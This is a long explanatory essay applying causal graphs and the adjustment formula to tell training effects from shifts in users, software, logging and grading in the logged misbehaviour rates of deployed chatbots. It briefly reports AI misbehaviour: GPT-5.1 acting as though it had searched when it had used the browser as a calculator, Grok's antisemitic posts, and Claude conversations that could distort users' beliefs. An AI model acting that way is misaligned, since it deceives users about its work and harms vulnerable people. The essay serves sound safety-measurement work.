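# Causal Graphs for Telling Training Effects from Changes in Use in the Misbehaviour Rates of Deployed AI Models

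## What a misbehaviour rate is and why it can fall without better training

The misbehaviour rate of a deployed AI model is the share of its responses, in a sample from real use, that a fixed grading procedure labels as a given kind of misbehaviour, such as hateful text or a false claim to have run a search. Developers use these rates to judge whether a model has become safer. Typically, a developer retrains a chatbot to produce less harmful output, releases it, and finds that the logged rate has dropped. The retraining may have caused the drop, but the rate would also drop if the people who used to ask for harmful things had gone elsewhere, or if the company had added a filter, changed which conversations it stores, or rewritten the grading instructions.

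*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's ChatGPT produced hateful content. The rate was 38.0 per 100,000 responses under GPT-5.1, 17.8 under its successor GPT-5.2, and 39.0 under GPT-5.4. Each model's sample comes from different weeks of traffic, with GPT-5.2's covering mid-December and January and GPT-5.4's covering two weeks in March. One good round of training followed by a bad one may well explain the changes, but nobody can tell from the three rates how much of the difference came from the models.

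### From traffic to a number

The calculation starts with the traffic, which is all the conversations people have with the product, but most developers can use only part of it. Williams and colleagues kept conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts, traffic from outside software that calls the model directly, and any conversation with a file attached. They then sampled about 200,000 of the remaining conversations for each of three models and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4.

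A grader, usually another language model given a written description of the misbehaviour, then labels the sample. Here the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which had 20 categories to check. It read each conversation but labelled only the last response. The rate is the number of flagged responses per 100,000 graded, so 273 flagged responses in a sample of 700,000 give a rate of 39.

Most of these events are rare, and small counts vary by chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a behaviour must occur about three times per 100,000 responses before a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing even one case. Extremist content in ChatGPT fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but in samples of that size this is a difference of two or three flagged responses, which could be chance. The halving in hateful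 content is based on dozens of cases and is much too large to be chance, so it needs a causal explanation.

### An average over kinds of prompt

A misbehaviour rate is an average, and the weights in the average come from the users. Sort the prompts into kinds, numbered 1 to n. Write p₁ for the share of prompts that are of kind 1 and r₁ for the misbehaviour rate on that kind alone, and so on for the rest. The overall rate R is then

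R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

The r's depend on the model and the software around it. The p's are the prompt mix, the distribution of conversations that reach the model in a given period. A change in either moves R.

Some kinds of message have a very small share p. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 10 messages in 100,000, so a model that answered all of them badly would add only 10 bad answers per 100,000 messages to the overall rate, and a small change in how many people with these signs write in would cause a large relative change in the harm.

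An invented example shows how far the average can mislead. Suppose that 1% of prompts try to obtain hateful text, and that this share halves in the month when a retrained model goes live. Suppose also that the new model misbehaves a fifth more often than the old one on every kind of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Share before | Rate before (per 100,000) | Share after | Rate after (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
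| Attempts to obtain hateful text | 1% | 2,000 | 0.5% | 2,400 |
| Everything else | 99% | 10 | 99.5% | 12 |
| All prompts | 100% | 29.9 | 100% | 23.9 |

The logged rate falls by a fifth overall, even though it rises in every subgroup. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Five things that move the rate

Training changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns a prompt into a response. New weights can raise or lower the misbehaviour rate on any kind of prompt. GPT-5.1 is a clear example of a rise, because it introduced a behaviour that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The training effect is the change in the misbehaviour rate that new weights cause when prompts and surrounding software are held fixed. The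 developer in the opening case wants to know this effect.

A model with the same weights can behave very differently in different software. The deployment layer is everything around the weights that shapes a response, including filters, memory, tools, the router that decides which model answers, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer puts ahead of every conversation. *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic and extremist posts during a 16-hour period in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction accidentally included in the system prompt, not the underlying model. By xAI's account, the misbehaviour therefore started and stopped without retraining.

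Changes to the deployment layer can be harder to spot. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic traced six weeks of complaints about its coding assistant, Claude Code, to three separate product changes. The model weights were unaffected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). One of the changes was a line in the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic admitted that at first it had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback. The complaints were about poor code, not harm, but anyone tracking a misbehaviour rate faces the same difficulty.

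The rate also depends on who uses the model and what they ask. OpenAI counts more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework in the United States at the height of the school year, and somewhat over 180 million a week in summer. Homework questions presumably draw very little hateful text. If so, the rate of hateful content falls when term starts and rises again in the summer holidays, even if the developer changes nothing. World events, new tools and big product changes also shift the mix of prompts, as OpenAI notes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A context effect is a change in the rate that comes from a different prompt mix, user population or deployment layer while the weights stay fixed.

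The other two sources change only the measurement and leave the responses the same. One is a change in what the developer logs. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use may disempower people, took its long-run trends from more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Rated conversations may be problematic more often than conversations in general. A developer that switched from rated conversations to a sample of all conversations could therefore see its misbehaviour rate fall immediately.

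Changes in grading can also lower the rate. If a company decides that quoting a hateful speech in a history lesson no longer counts as hateful content, the rate drops at once. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's results on a set of difficult test prompts because the graders had changed since OpenAI first published them. Graders also make mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare.

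A model's training and the safeguards around it often change at the same time. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's undesired responses in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%. Over the same period, it had updated the default model, begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models, widened access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. For suicide and self-harm, the company credits its estimated 65% reduction to both the improved model and the additional safeguards. Clinicians also compared the new model's answers in difficult conversations with those of an older model, GPT-4o, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. This is good evidence that the new model handles such conversations better than GPT-4o, but it can't be used to work out how much of the 65% reduction came from the model, because OpenAI measured that reduction against an August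 version of GPT-5.

Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, weekly misbehaviour rates varied more within a single model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI was updating system prompts and making other adjustments in those weeks, so the variation cannot all be attributed to users. Whatever its cause, this variation makes a before-and-after chart hard for a developer to interpret, because a change of similar size can occur without a new model.

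### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows which of these things affect which others. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would directly change the second. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a cause as something that changes an outcome when it is perturbed. A small graph for a chatbot has arrows from the weights and the prompt to the response, and from the response to the grader's label.

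The arrows may not form a loop, so statisticians also call the graph a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Users react to what a chatbot writes, and the graph can show this without a loop if each moment has its own nodes. Today's response affects what the user wants tomorrow, which affects tomorrow's prompt, so every arrow points forward in time. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses this method in its graph of the system that places advertisements on the Bing search engine.

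The arrows an analyst leaves out of a causal graph matter more than the ones she draws, because a missing arrow assumes no direct effect at all, while a drawn arrow allows for an effect of any size, including a negligible one. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) locates the assumptions of a causal analysis in the missing arrows. An analyst cannot confirm these assumptions one by one from logs alone. For instance, if she draws no arrow from the new weights to the prompt mix, she assumes that people will keep asking for the same things whatever the model is like.

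What the graph adds to ordinary statistics is a distinction between seeing a variable take a value and setting it. Suppose a router sends emotionally fraught conversations to a new, safer model and leaves the rest with the old one. An analyst who sees that the new model handled a conversation has learned something about the conversation, namely that it was probably a difficult one. Had she set the model, by sending every conversation to the new one regardless of content, its presence would carry no such information. Pearl writes the two quantities as

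P(misbehaviour | model = new)  and  P(misbehaviour | do(model = new))

The "do" marks an intervention, which replaces the rule that normally sets the variable, here the router's, with a constant. In the graph, this removes every arrow that points into the variable and leaves the others in place. Logs give the left-hand quantity directly, but the training effect depends on the right-hand one, with the deployment layer otherwise unchanged.

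The two differ in the router example because of a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. How fraught a conversation is affects both which model answers it and how likely the answer is to go wrong. The safer model gets the hard cases and may end up with the worse record. Bottou and colleagues show the same problem in a medical comparison from the 1980s. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350, yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had been giving surgery mostly to patients with large stones. Comparing like with like corrects for confounders the analyst has measured, but not for those she has not thought of.

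A mediator lies on the path by which a cause produces its effect. If retraining leads a model to search the web more often, and answers based on a search contain fewer invented facts, then searching is a mediator between the weights and the rate of fabrication. An analyst who compares only conversations with equal amounts of searching leaves out the part of the improvement that came from searching. So although it is right to hold a confounder constant, it is wrong to hold a mediator constant when the aim is to measure the whole training effect.

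With a collider the arrows run the other way, from two variables into an effect they share. Suppose users press thumbs down if the reply was bad or if they are angry. Take 100 conversations, 50 with angry users and 50 with calm ones, and let five replies in each group be bad. All 50 angry users press the button, and so do the five calm users who got bad replies. Across all 100 conversations, mood is unrelated to the quality of the reply. Among the 55 with a thumbs down, 10% of the angry users and all of the calm ones had a bad reply, so the model appears to treat calm users worse. Pearl gives a simpler example with two independent coin tosses. Once someone reports that at least one coin came up tails, learning that the first was heads tells us that the second was tails. Any log that keeps only rated, reported or flagged conversations can create associations of this kind.

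### The cost of a wrong answer

The developer in the invented example would probably credit its retraining with the fall from 29.9 to 23.9. It would keep the new weights, which are worse on every kind of prompt, and might well use the same method on its next model. When the people looking for hateful text come back and their prompts again make up 1% of the total, the rate is 35.9, a fifth higher than before the retraining.

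Crediting training with a fall that the deployment layer caused creates a different problem. If a filter in the chat product caused the fall, customers who build on the bare model through their own software get none of the protection, and a later redesign of the product may remove the filter without anyone realising what it was for. The opposite error is also possible. A developer whose retraining cut misbehaviour on every kind of prompt, but who released the retrained model in a month when hostile traffic doubled, may see the rate go up and abandon retraining that worked.

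## The causal graph of a deployed model and what it can identify

A graph of weights, prompt, response and label is enough to explain the method. A developer comparing two months of logs needs four more variables, for a total of eight, to account for the calendar, the users, the surrounding software and the log itself. The right-hand column of the table lists the direct causes of each variable, and the graph has an arrow from each cause to that variable.

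| Symbol | Variable | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| T | Calendar time and outside events | None in the graph |
| M | Weights that the developer has in service | T |
| S | Deployment layer, as it acts on this response | T, X |
| U | Users and their intent | T, and M with a delay |
| X | Conversation so far, up to the message awaiting an answer | U, and the model's own earlier replies |
| Y | Response | M, S, X |
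| L | Whether the log includes the conversation | T, U, X, Y |
| G | Grader's label | T, X, Y |

### The arrows

T stands for the date and what is happening in the world at the time, such as exams, elections and news stories. It has an arrow to M because developers replace the weights on particular days, sometimes in response to events, and an arrow to S because they also edit the software, often on a different schedule. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of system prompts, describes them as the main control product teams have over an assistant. The prompts set its tools, output format and rules for refusing or escalating requests, and they change from version to version.

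*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes a check for such changes. The developer sends a fixed set of requests to two consecutive versions of the system and counts how often the type of outcome differs, for instance when one version answers and the other refuses. Since X is the same for both, a difference beyond chance must come from M or S, but the count can't show which. It also misses a change from a harmless answer to a hateful one, because both are answers.

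The arrow from T to U covers who uses the model and what they want. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, points out that advertising, press coverage and seasonal demand tend to coincide with the launch of a new version. Even the day of the week can change a logged outcome. On the question site Academia Stack Exchange, answers posted on Mondays score higher than answers posted on Fridays, according to Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*. Questions and page views follow the same weekly pattern, so the higher scores probably come from a bigger audience rather than better writing. Loghmani added the words "Happy Monday!" to the Monday answers and trained a model to prefer high-scoring answers. That model used the word "Happy" in 21% of its own answers, compared with 14% for a model that had only learned to imitate the data.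 A developer that trains on its own logs can build this kind of confounding into its next model.

Users write the prompts, so U has an arrow to X. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how much real prompts vary in WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI models through a free service in 2023 and 2024. One of their measures runs from 0, for two sets with almost nothing in common, to 1, for sets that match. Prompts from earlier and later periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different regions only 0.05. People who trade their data for free access may not be typical users, but a company that opens its chatbot to a new country should still expect a very different X.

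X has an arrow to S because the software reacts to content. A router picks a model based on the content, and a filter may stop a request before it reaches any model. Two conversations on the same day can therefore go through different software, and risky conversations are the most likely to get special handling. In this graph, M is the set of weights the developer has made the default. An analyst who instead defines M as the model that actually answered must add an arrow from S to M, which makes X a confounder, as in the earlier router example.

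The response Y depends only on M, S and X. By leaving out arrows from T and U to Y, the analyst assumes that the same weights and software, given the same conversation, misbehave as often in May as in March, whoever the user is.

Whether a conversation enters the log depends on the user's privacy settings, content such as attached files, and the retention rules at the time. If the log holds only rated replies, inclusion also depends on the reply itself. The label G depends on what the grader reads, and on T because developers rewrite the grading instructions.

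Finally, M has a delayed arrow to U. People whose requests the new model refuses may stop using the product, and people who hear that the model is easy to fool may start. The delay keeps the graph free of loops. Similarly, within a conversation, the model's first reply is part of the X for its second.

### Earlier graphs

No published graph for language models appears to contain all eight variables, so this one combines pieces from several works. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) comes closest, with a graph of five variables: the context, the user's hidden state, the model the user chose, the output and a score for the output. The hidden state affects both the choice and the score. For example, someone who likes concise prose picks a terse model and then rates it highly. Their graph has no calendar, deployment layer, log or grader. Its arrow from the user to the score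 can be dropped for a misbehaviour rate if the grader reads only the conversation, but not for a thumbs-down rate.

Tribbia, who works at Google, draws a second graph, with the model version, the user's characteristics, the user's tasks, the model's quality on each task and how much the user then uses the product. It includes the confusion around a launch, but its outcome is engagement, not misbehaviour.

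The most useful precedent is an older one from search advertising. Bottou and colleagues described the system that places advertisements on Bing's result pages as a series of equations, one for each variable. The user's intent produces a query. The query and the advertisers' stock of ads determine which ads are eligible and what the advertisers bid. A statistical model scores the ads by how likely people are to click on them, the system arranges the winners on the page, and the user clicks or doesn't. Scores and prices have no arrow directly to clicks, because users never see them. The engineers knew most of the equations because they had built those parts of the system, but they did not know how intent becomes a query or how a page leads to a click. A chatbot developer is in much the same position, since it can run its own weights and software on any input but has no equation for what people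 decide to type.

Bottou and colleagues also give a real example of a misleading total. Using 4,000 result pages from three hours of Bing traffic, they compared how often people clicked the second ad when the first ad had a low or a high estimated chance of a click.

| Estimated click chance of the top ad | Clicks on second ad, all pages | Pages where the second ad's own estimate is low | Pages where it is high |
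|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, a strong top ad goes with more clicks on the ad below it, but among pages whose second ads have similar estimates, it goes with fewer. The user's intent most likely explains this, because people who are shopping click on ads in every position and their searches also bring up ads with high estimates. Bottou and colleagues do not fully trust the split figures either, since an unknown confounder could reverse the conclusion again.

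To do statistics on such a system, they treat each page as a separate trial. They assume that intent and ad stock come from a fixed distribution and that the outcome of one page has no effect on the others, which they call the isolation assumption. It is only roughly true, because every page slightly alters how satisfied people are with the service, and these changes add up to a measurable effect after a few weeks. They therefore recommend tracking extra quantities, such as human ratings of how relevant the ads are, to check whether the assumption holds. An analyst who treats a chatbot's conversations as independent draws from a fixed population makes the same assumption and so omits the delayed arrow from M to U. The omission is probably harmless over two days but much less so over two months.

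### Three quantities that a developer might want

In a hypothetical deployment, a classifier labels each prompt as high-risk or not. A new model goes live between the two periods being compared, while the deployment layer, logging and grading stay the same.

| Period | High-risk share | Rate on high-risk prompts | Rate on other prompts | Overall rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 5% | 0.01% | 109.8 |
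| After | 1% | 4% | 0.01% | 49.9 |

The raw before-and-after difference is a fall of 59.9. It compares P(G | L = 1, T = after) with P(G | L = 1, T = before), where G means "the grader flags the response". Every arrow out of T in the graph can contribute to this difference.

The training effect is smaller. On the old mix of prompts, the new model's rate is 2% of 4% plus 98% of 0.01%, or 89.8 per 100,000, so the new weights account for a fall of 20.0. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) calls an effect of this kind a natural direct effect, the effect that remains when an intermediate variable keeps the level it had before the change. The size of the effect depends on the mix, since the same improvement in the weights prevents half as many bad responses when there are half as many high-risk prompts. A developer that reports a training effect should therefore also report which mix it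 used.

A release can also change who uses the product, and the total effect of the release includes that change. Suppose half the drop in high-risk prompts happened because the new model refused people, who then left, and the other half because of a holiday. Without the holiday, 1.5% of prompts after the release would have been high-risk, and the rate would have been 69.9. The total effect of the release is then a fall of about 40, which is twice the training effect and two thirds of the raw difference.

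A team choosing between two training methods needs the training effect, because it wants to know how the weights will behave with the next group of users. An executive who asks how much less harm the product does since the release needs the total effect. The total effect may still overstate the release's benefit, since the people who left may be getting the same harmful text from a competitor.

### When to adjust for the prompt mix

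In the example, two paths between the weights and the response pass through the prompt mix. The first is M ← T → U → X → Y. The holiday coincided with the release of the new weights and changed what people asked, so this change in prompts is confounding, and the analyst wants to remove it. The second is M → U → X → Y. The new weights drove some users away, which changed the prompt mix. The mix is a mediator on this path, so this change is part of the release's effect.

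Comparing responses to the same X removes both routes, the holiday and the departures. This works for estimating the training effect, but to estimate the total effect she needs to remove only the holiday. She can't easily do this from the logs, because they don't record why a prompt is missing. She needs either outside information about the holiday, such as data from the same weeks in an earlier year, or a release to randomly chosen users.

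The timing of a measurement also matters. Tribbia simulated 100,000 users over 26 weeks and three model versions, with a known effect of quality on how often people used the product. An estimate that classified users by their tasks in the first seven weeks, before the later versions arrived, recovered 87% of the true effect, while one that used their current tasks recovered 62%. People may move towards tasks that a new version does well, so their current tasks already reflect part of their response to the release. The simulation was built to fit Tribbia's graph, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real product.

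### The adjustment formula

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, showed how to use a diagram to decide whether data from ordinary operation, without an experiment, are enough to compute a causal effect. If they are, the diagram also yields the formula. For a deployed model with a constant deployment layer the derivation is short. Let Y now stand for "the response is misbehaviour". The aim is the probability of Y if the developer sets the weights to m. Begin by splitting it up by prompt:

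P(Y | do(M=m)) = Σₓ P(Y | do(M=m), X=x) · P(X=x | do(M=m))

This is only arithmetic, the earlier average over kinds of prompt with an intervention added. The next step uses the graph. Within a short period, before users have had time to react, and leaving aside the model's own earlier replies, M has no arrow leading to X. Setting the weights therefore doesn't change the distribution of prompts, and the last term becomes P(X=x).

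The other term still contains a "do". But once X is fixed, the only remaining connection between M and Y is the effect of the weights themselves. Seeing the new model answer prompt x is then as informative as making it answer prompt x, and the "do" can go:

P(Y | do(M=m)) = Σₓ P(Y | M=m, X=x) · P(X=x)

This is the adjustment formula. Every term on the right can be computed from the logs, if the logging and grading are sound. With the old mix as P(X=x), the formula gives 109.8 for the old weights and 89.8 for the new ones. If the release does change the prompts, the step that replaced the last term is invalid and the sum is no longer the total effect. The sum is still the rate that the weights would produce on the chosen mix, which is the rate needed to calculate the training effect.

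The formula depends on three conditions, and the graph helps with only one of them.

**No open back-door path.** A back-door path is a route from M to Y that starts with an arrow pointing into M, so any association it carries is not an effect of M. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives the rule for blocking such a path. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks a path if at least one of them lies on the path and has an arrow leading out of it along the path. A path is also blocked if it contains a collider and the set includes neither the collider nor anything the collider causes.

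Holding X fixed blocks the path M ← T → U → X → Y but not M ← T → S → Y. If the developer changed the system prompt at about the same time as the weights, the analyst also has to hold S fixed and use P(Y | M=m, S=s, X=x) for one chosen software version s.

The formula requires overlap, meaning a rate for every kind of prompt in the chosen mix under both models. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, distinguishes gaps that arise by chance from gaps that are there by nature. If a rare kind of prompt happens to be missing from this month's sample, a bigger sample may fix the problem. If a filter introduced with the new model blocks every prompt of some kind, no sample will contain the new model's answers to those prompts. Software that changed on the day of the release creates the same problem. For example, if the system prompt changed that day, no logged conversation combines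 the old weights with the new system prompt, so even a very large log can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Setting M to the new weights is a very well-defined intervention, because the weights are a file that the developer can load. Making the prompts less hostile is less well defined, because a prompt can be reworded in many ways that may have different effects.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Merely paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, so the first figure is little evidence of gender bias. Every edit to a text changes its wording as well as the feature the researcher meant to change. Effects of M can therefore be identified more reliably than effects of any single feature of X. Even with M, though, a developer learns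 only the effect of one set of weights compared with another. If the new weights differ in size and training data as well as in safety training, the developer can't attribute the effect to the safety training alone.

### Carrying a result to other users

The developer may want to know how the new model will behave for people who are not in its logs, such as the customers of a business that builds on it. Pearl and Bareinboim devised selection diagrams for this problem. The analyst starts from a causal graph that both populations share. She adds a square with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism might differ between them, either because the variable responds differently to its causes or because influences left out of the graph differ. She assumes that variables without a square have the same mechanism in both populations.

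Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the square points only at age, they can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's ages. The corresponding formula for a chatbot is

P\*(Y | do(M=m)) = Σₓ P(Y | do(M=m), X=x) · P\*(X=x)

where the asterisk marks the new population. The new population supplies only its prompts, and the rates come from the old one.

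*Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* states a rule for when this works, which applies to the graph with all arrows into the treatment removed. If holding the measured variables fixed blocks every path from the squares to the outcome, reweighting is enough. If the paths are blocked without holding anything fixed, the result carries over unchanged. In the business example, a square on U is not a problem as long as the analyst has the customers' prompts, because X blocks the path. The business also writes its own system prompt, which puts a square on S, and S has an arrow straight to Y. The analyst therefore needs misbehaviour rates measured under that system prompt. If the business had fine-tuned the weights, there would be a square on Y itself, and she could not carry the rates over at all.

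Two periods of one deployment are also two populations. Like the square nodes in a selection diagram, T points to every variable whose mechanism may have changed between them. T has no arrow to Y, so a rate measured on a prompt in March can be used as the same model's rate on that prompt in May.

A variation on the Los Angeles trial shows what can go wrong with imperfect measurements. Suppose the trial recorded language skill but not age. Language skill tends to vary with age and has no effect on the treatment or the outcome. New Yorkers have different language skills. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers just acquire these skills younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the result may need correcting. The recorded data fit both explanations equally well. Even people with the same skill score can differ in age between the two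 cities, and so can respond differently to the treatment. A topic label on a prompt is a similarly imperfect measurement, because it gives some information about what the user wants but leaves out a great deal.

### Hidden intent

The analyst in the invented deployment found a training effect of 20.0 by comparing high-risk prompts only with other high-risk prompts. Suppose two groups of people send these prompts. People in the first group are determined to get harmful text and have learned how to ask for it, and 9% of their prompts succeed. People in the second group are curious and ask once in plain words, and 1% of their prompts succeed. The classifier labels both groups' prompts as high-risk.

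| Period | Determined (rate 9%) | Curious (rate 1%) | Rate on all high-risk prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| After | 37.5% | 62.5% | 4% |

The rate on high-risk prompts again falls from 5% to 4%, but the model has not changed and fails as often as it used to with each type of user. With the original mix of determined, curious and ordinary users, the rate would still be 109.8, so the training effect is zero and the whole fall of 59.9 comes from the change in that mix. The adjusted figure of 89.8 was wrong, although the analyst applied the formula correctly to the labels she had.

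The error can also hide a model that has become worse. If the determined share had dropped to 25%, the old weights would have produced a rate of 3% on high-risk prompts. An observed rate of 4% would then mean that the new weights fail a third more often on these prompts, even though the logged rate had fallen.

Bulbulia advises researchers without a randomised experiment to assume that they have missed some common causes, and to calculate how strong these would have to be to overturn the result. Here, a drop of 12.5 percentage points in the share of determined users would be enough, and this could easily happen if one online forum lost interest. If determined users had succeeded with 6% of their prompts and the others with 4%, instead of 9% and 1%, every determined user would have had to leave to overturn it. The result is therefore more secure when prompts with the same label are about equally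 dangerous, which a developer can check by having people read a sample of them.

More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, construct a simple case in which a model predicts one quantity from another. In one version the target causes the predictor and the target's average shifts, while in the other the predictor causes the target and the predictor's average shifts. The model's error changes by the same amount in both, so nobody can tell from that change which mechanism changed. Their method for attributing such changes to causes requires a known causal graph in which every variable is observed, but users' intent is not observed.

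### Conditioning on the full input

A user's hidden intent can affect a language model's response only through the input, because the response depends on the weights and on the text and other data that the software feeds into them. If a determined user gets more harmful text than a curious one, the reason must be something in the input, such as a fictional framing, a claim to be a nurse or a fifth attempt after four refusals. This distinguishes hidden intent from the unmeasured confounders in medicine that often have no remedy. Frailty, for example, slows a patient's recovery whether or not anyone recorded it, because it acts directly on her body.

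In the graph, intent affects the response only through the path U → X → Y. Holding all of X fixed, word for word, blocks this path even though nobody has measured U. Holding only a topic label fixed does not block it, because prompts with the same label still differ in wording, and the wording varies with intent. The analyst in the example therefore needed to compare the two models on identical prompts, not just prompts of the same kind, but did not need to know which users were determined.

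Jin and Syrgkanis formally assume that the user's hidden state is independent of the output, given the context and the model. They consider this natural for a system that generates one reply and keeps no memory of the user, but warn that it generally fails in interactions with several rounds. A user who didn't get what he wanted will write a different second message from one who did, so the course of the conversation depends on intent even when the first message is the same. An analyst can largely restore the assumption by taking a single response as her unit and including everything before it in X. However, this also holds the earlier replies fixed. If the new model would have calmed the user down in its first reply, a comparison that starts at the fifth message misses that effect.

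Jin and Syrgkanis also require the context to include everything that affected the model at the time, and a chatbot receives much more than the visible conversation. Its memory feature may insert notes from earlier chats, which gives U a second route to the response, through S. The input also includes search results and uploaded files, and a web search in May returns different pages from one in March. The route is closed if the developer stores all of this along with the conversation. If it stores only the messages, two conversations that look identical in the log may have given the model different inputs.

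An analyst who has only the logs can't make much use of the full input, because almost no long conversation occurs twice. Matching on exact text blocks every path through the user, but both models answered hardly any of the same prompts, so overlap fails. Matching on broad topics gives plenty of overlap but lets intent vary within each topic. Finer labels reduce that variation but leave fewer prompts under each label. In the example, a sample of 100,000 responses from the later period contains 1,000 high-risk prompts. If these are divided evenly into 100 narrow kinds, each kind has 10 prompts, on which a model with a 4% failure rate would produce 0.4 bad responses on average. Unlike the doctor, the developer can give a stored input to both models and so create the overlap that the logs lack.

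## Before-and-after comparisons of deployment logs

Much of the public evidence compares the misbehaviour rate in deployment logs before and after some change. This is simpler than giving two models the same stored inputs, which requires access to private conversations and the computing power to answer them again. Anthropic and OpenAI have published three before-and-after comparisons in enough detail to place them on the graph.

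### A rise in Claude's logs during 2025

The trend analysis in *Who's in Charge?* covers October 2024 to November 2025. It measures disempowerment potential, a conversation's potential to lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. The researchers drew about 43,000 rated conversations from each full month. Claude Opus 4.5 graded them all under the same instructions, so the trend can't come from a change in grading. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

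Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, so the new weights may have caused the rise. But the six topics with the highest rates, which include mental health and personal relationships, also grew as a share of the rated conversations, while software development's share shrank. In ordinary Claude traffic in December 2025, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If 5% of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by about 0.35 percentage points with no change in the model.

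The researchers therefore looked at the rates within the six high-risk topics, and these had also risen. A change in the topic mix alone would not have affected them, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The rise probably extended beyond the risky topics. For each topic, the researchers correlated the monthly share of conversations with the monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. Software's share was falling, so its negative correlation suggests that the rate within software conversations was rising. A cause that raises rates in both growing and shrinking topics must be fairly general, such as new weights or a change in the whole user base. The researchers say the positive correlations are consistent with users preferring disempowering conversations, although they can't rule out confounding. The correlations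 are weak evidence for such a preference, because any two quantities that both climb for a year tend to be strongly correlated.

The check within topics can't detect a change inside a topic, such as a growing share of people in crisis among those who ask about mental health. Signs that users were vulnerable became more common, with moderate vulnerability reaching about 4% of rated conversations by November. The researchers doubt that people's lives became steadily harder over the year. They think it more plausible that users had become more willing to talk about their troubles, or that different people were rating conversations. The raters may have changed, for instance, because better models had fewer basic failures for users to complain about.

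Conversation length may matter too. In most of the conversations that distorted a user's view of reality, the distortion grew as the exchange went on. If people talked to Claude for longer in late 2025, that alone would raise the rate within every topic.

The grading scheme makes it even harder to separate the model's effect from that of its users. A conversation counts as severe for value judgements when the user systematically hands moral judgement over to the assistant, which describes the user's messages at least as much as Claude's replies. On the graph, this is the arrow from X to G. A more deferential group of users would raise the rate even if Claude answered every message as before. Comparing only conversations with equally vulnerable users would not solve this, because a warmer model may encourage people to confide in it, which would make vulnerability partly a mediator.

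Finally, the researchers noted that the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping on the day of the release, and they concluded that the release alone can't fully explain the rise. Claude's users don't all switch models on the same day, which weakens this argument. In one week of December 2025, about 60% of conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rest used other models. If people moved to the Claude 4 models gradually, a sharp difference between the old and new weights would still produce a gradual rise in the pooled rate.

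Splitting the log by model would show whether this happened, but it would introduce confounding, since people choose models to suit their tasks. In a March report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that paying users chose its Opus models for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones.

*Who's in Charge?* suggests that the rise probably had several causes. New models may also have changed who used Claude, who rated it and how they behaved, which is the delayed arrow from M to U. This caution is justified, because new weights, different users and longer conversations would all fit the pattern. The evidence shows only that something other than the topic mix changed.

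### A fall in ChatGPT's undesired responses to people in distress

OpenAI made a more definite claim in October 2025, of a fall of 65% to 80%. The table compares the falls reported for production traffic (real use of the product) with the clinicians' ratings and the results of automated tests. It also gives the fall in failure rate implied by the test scores.

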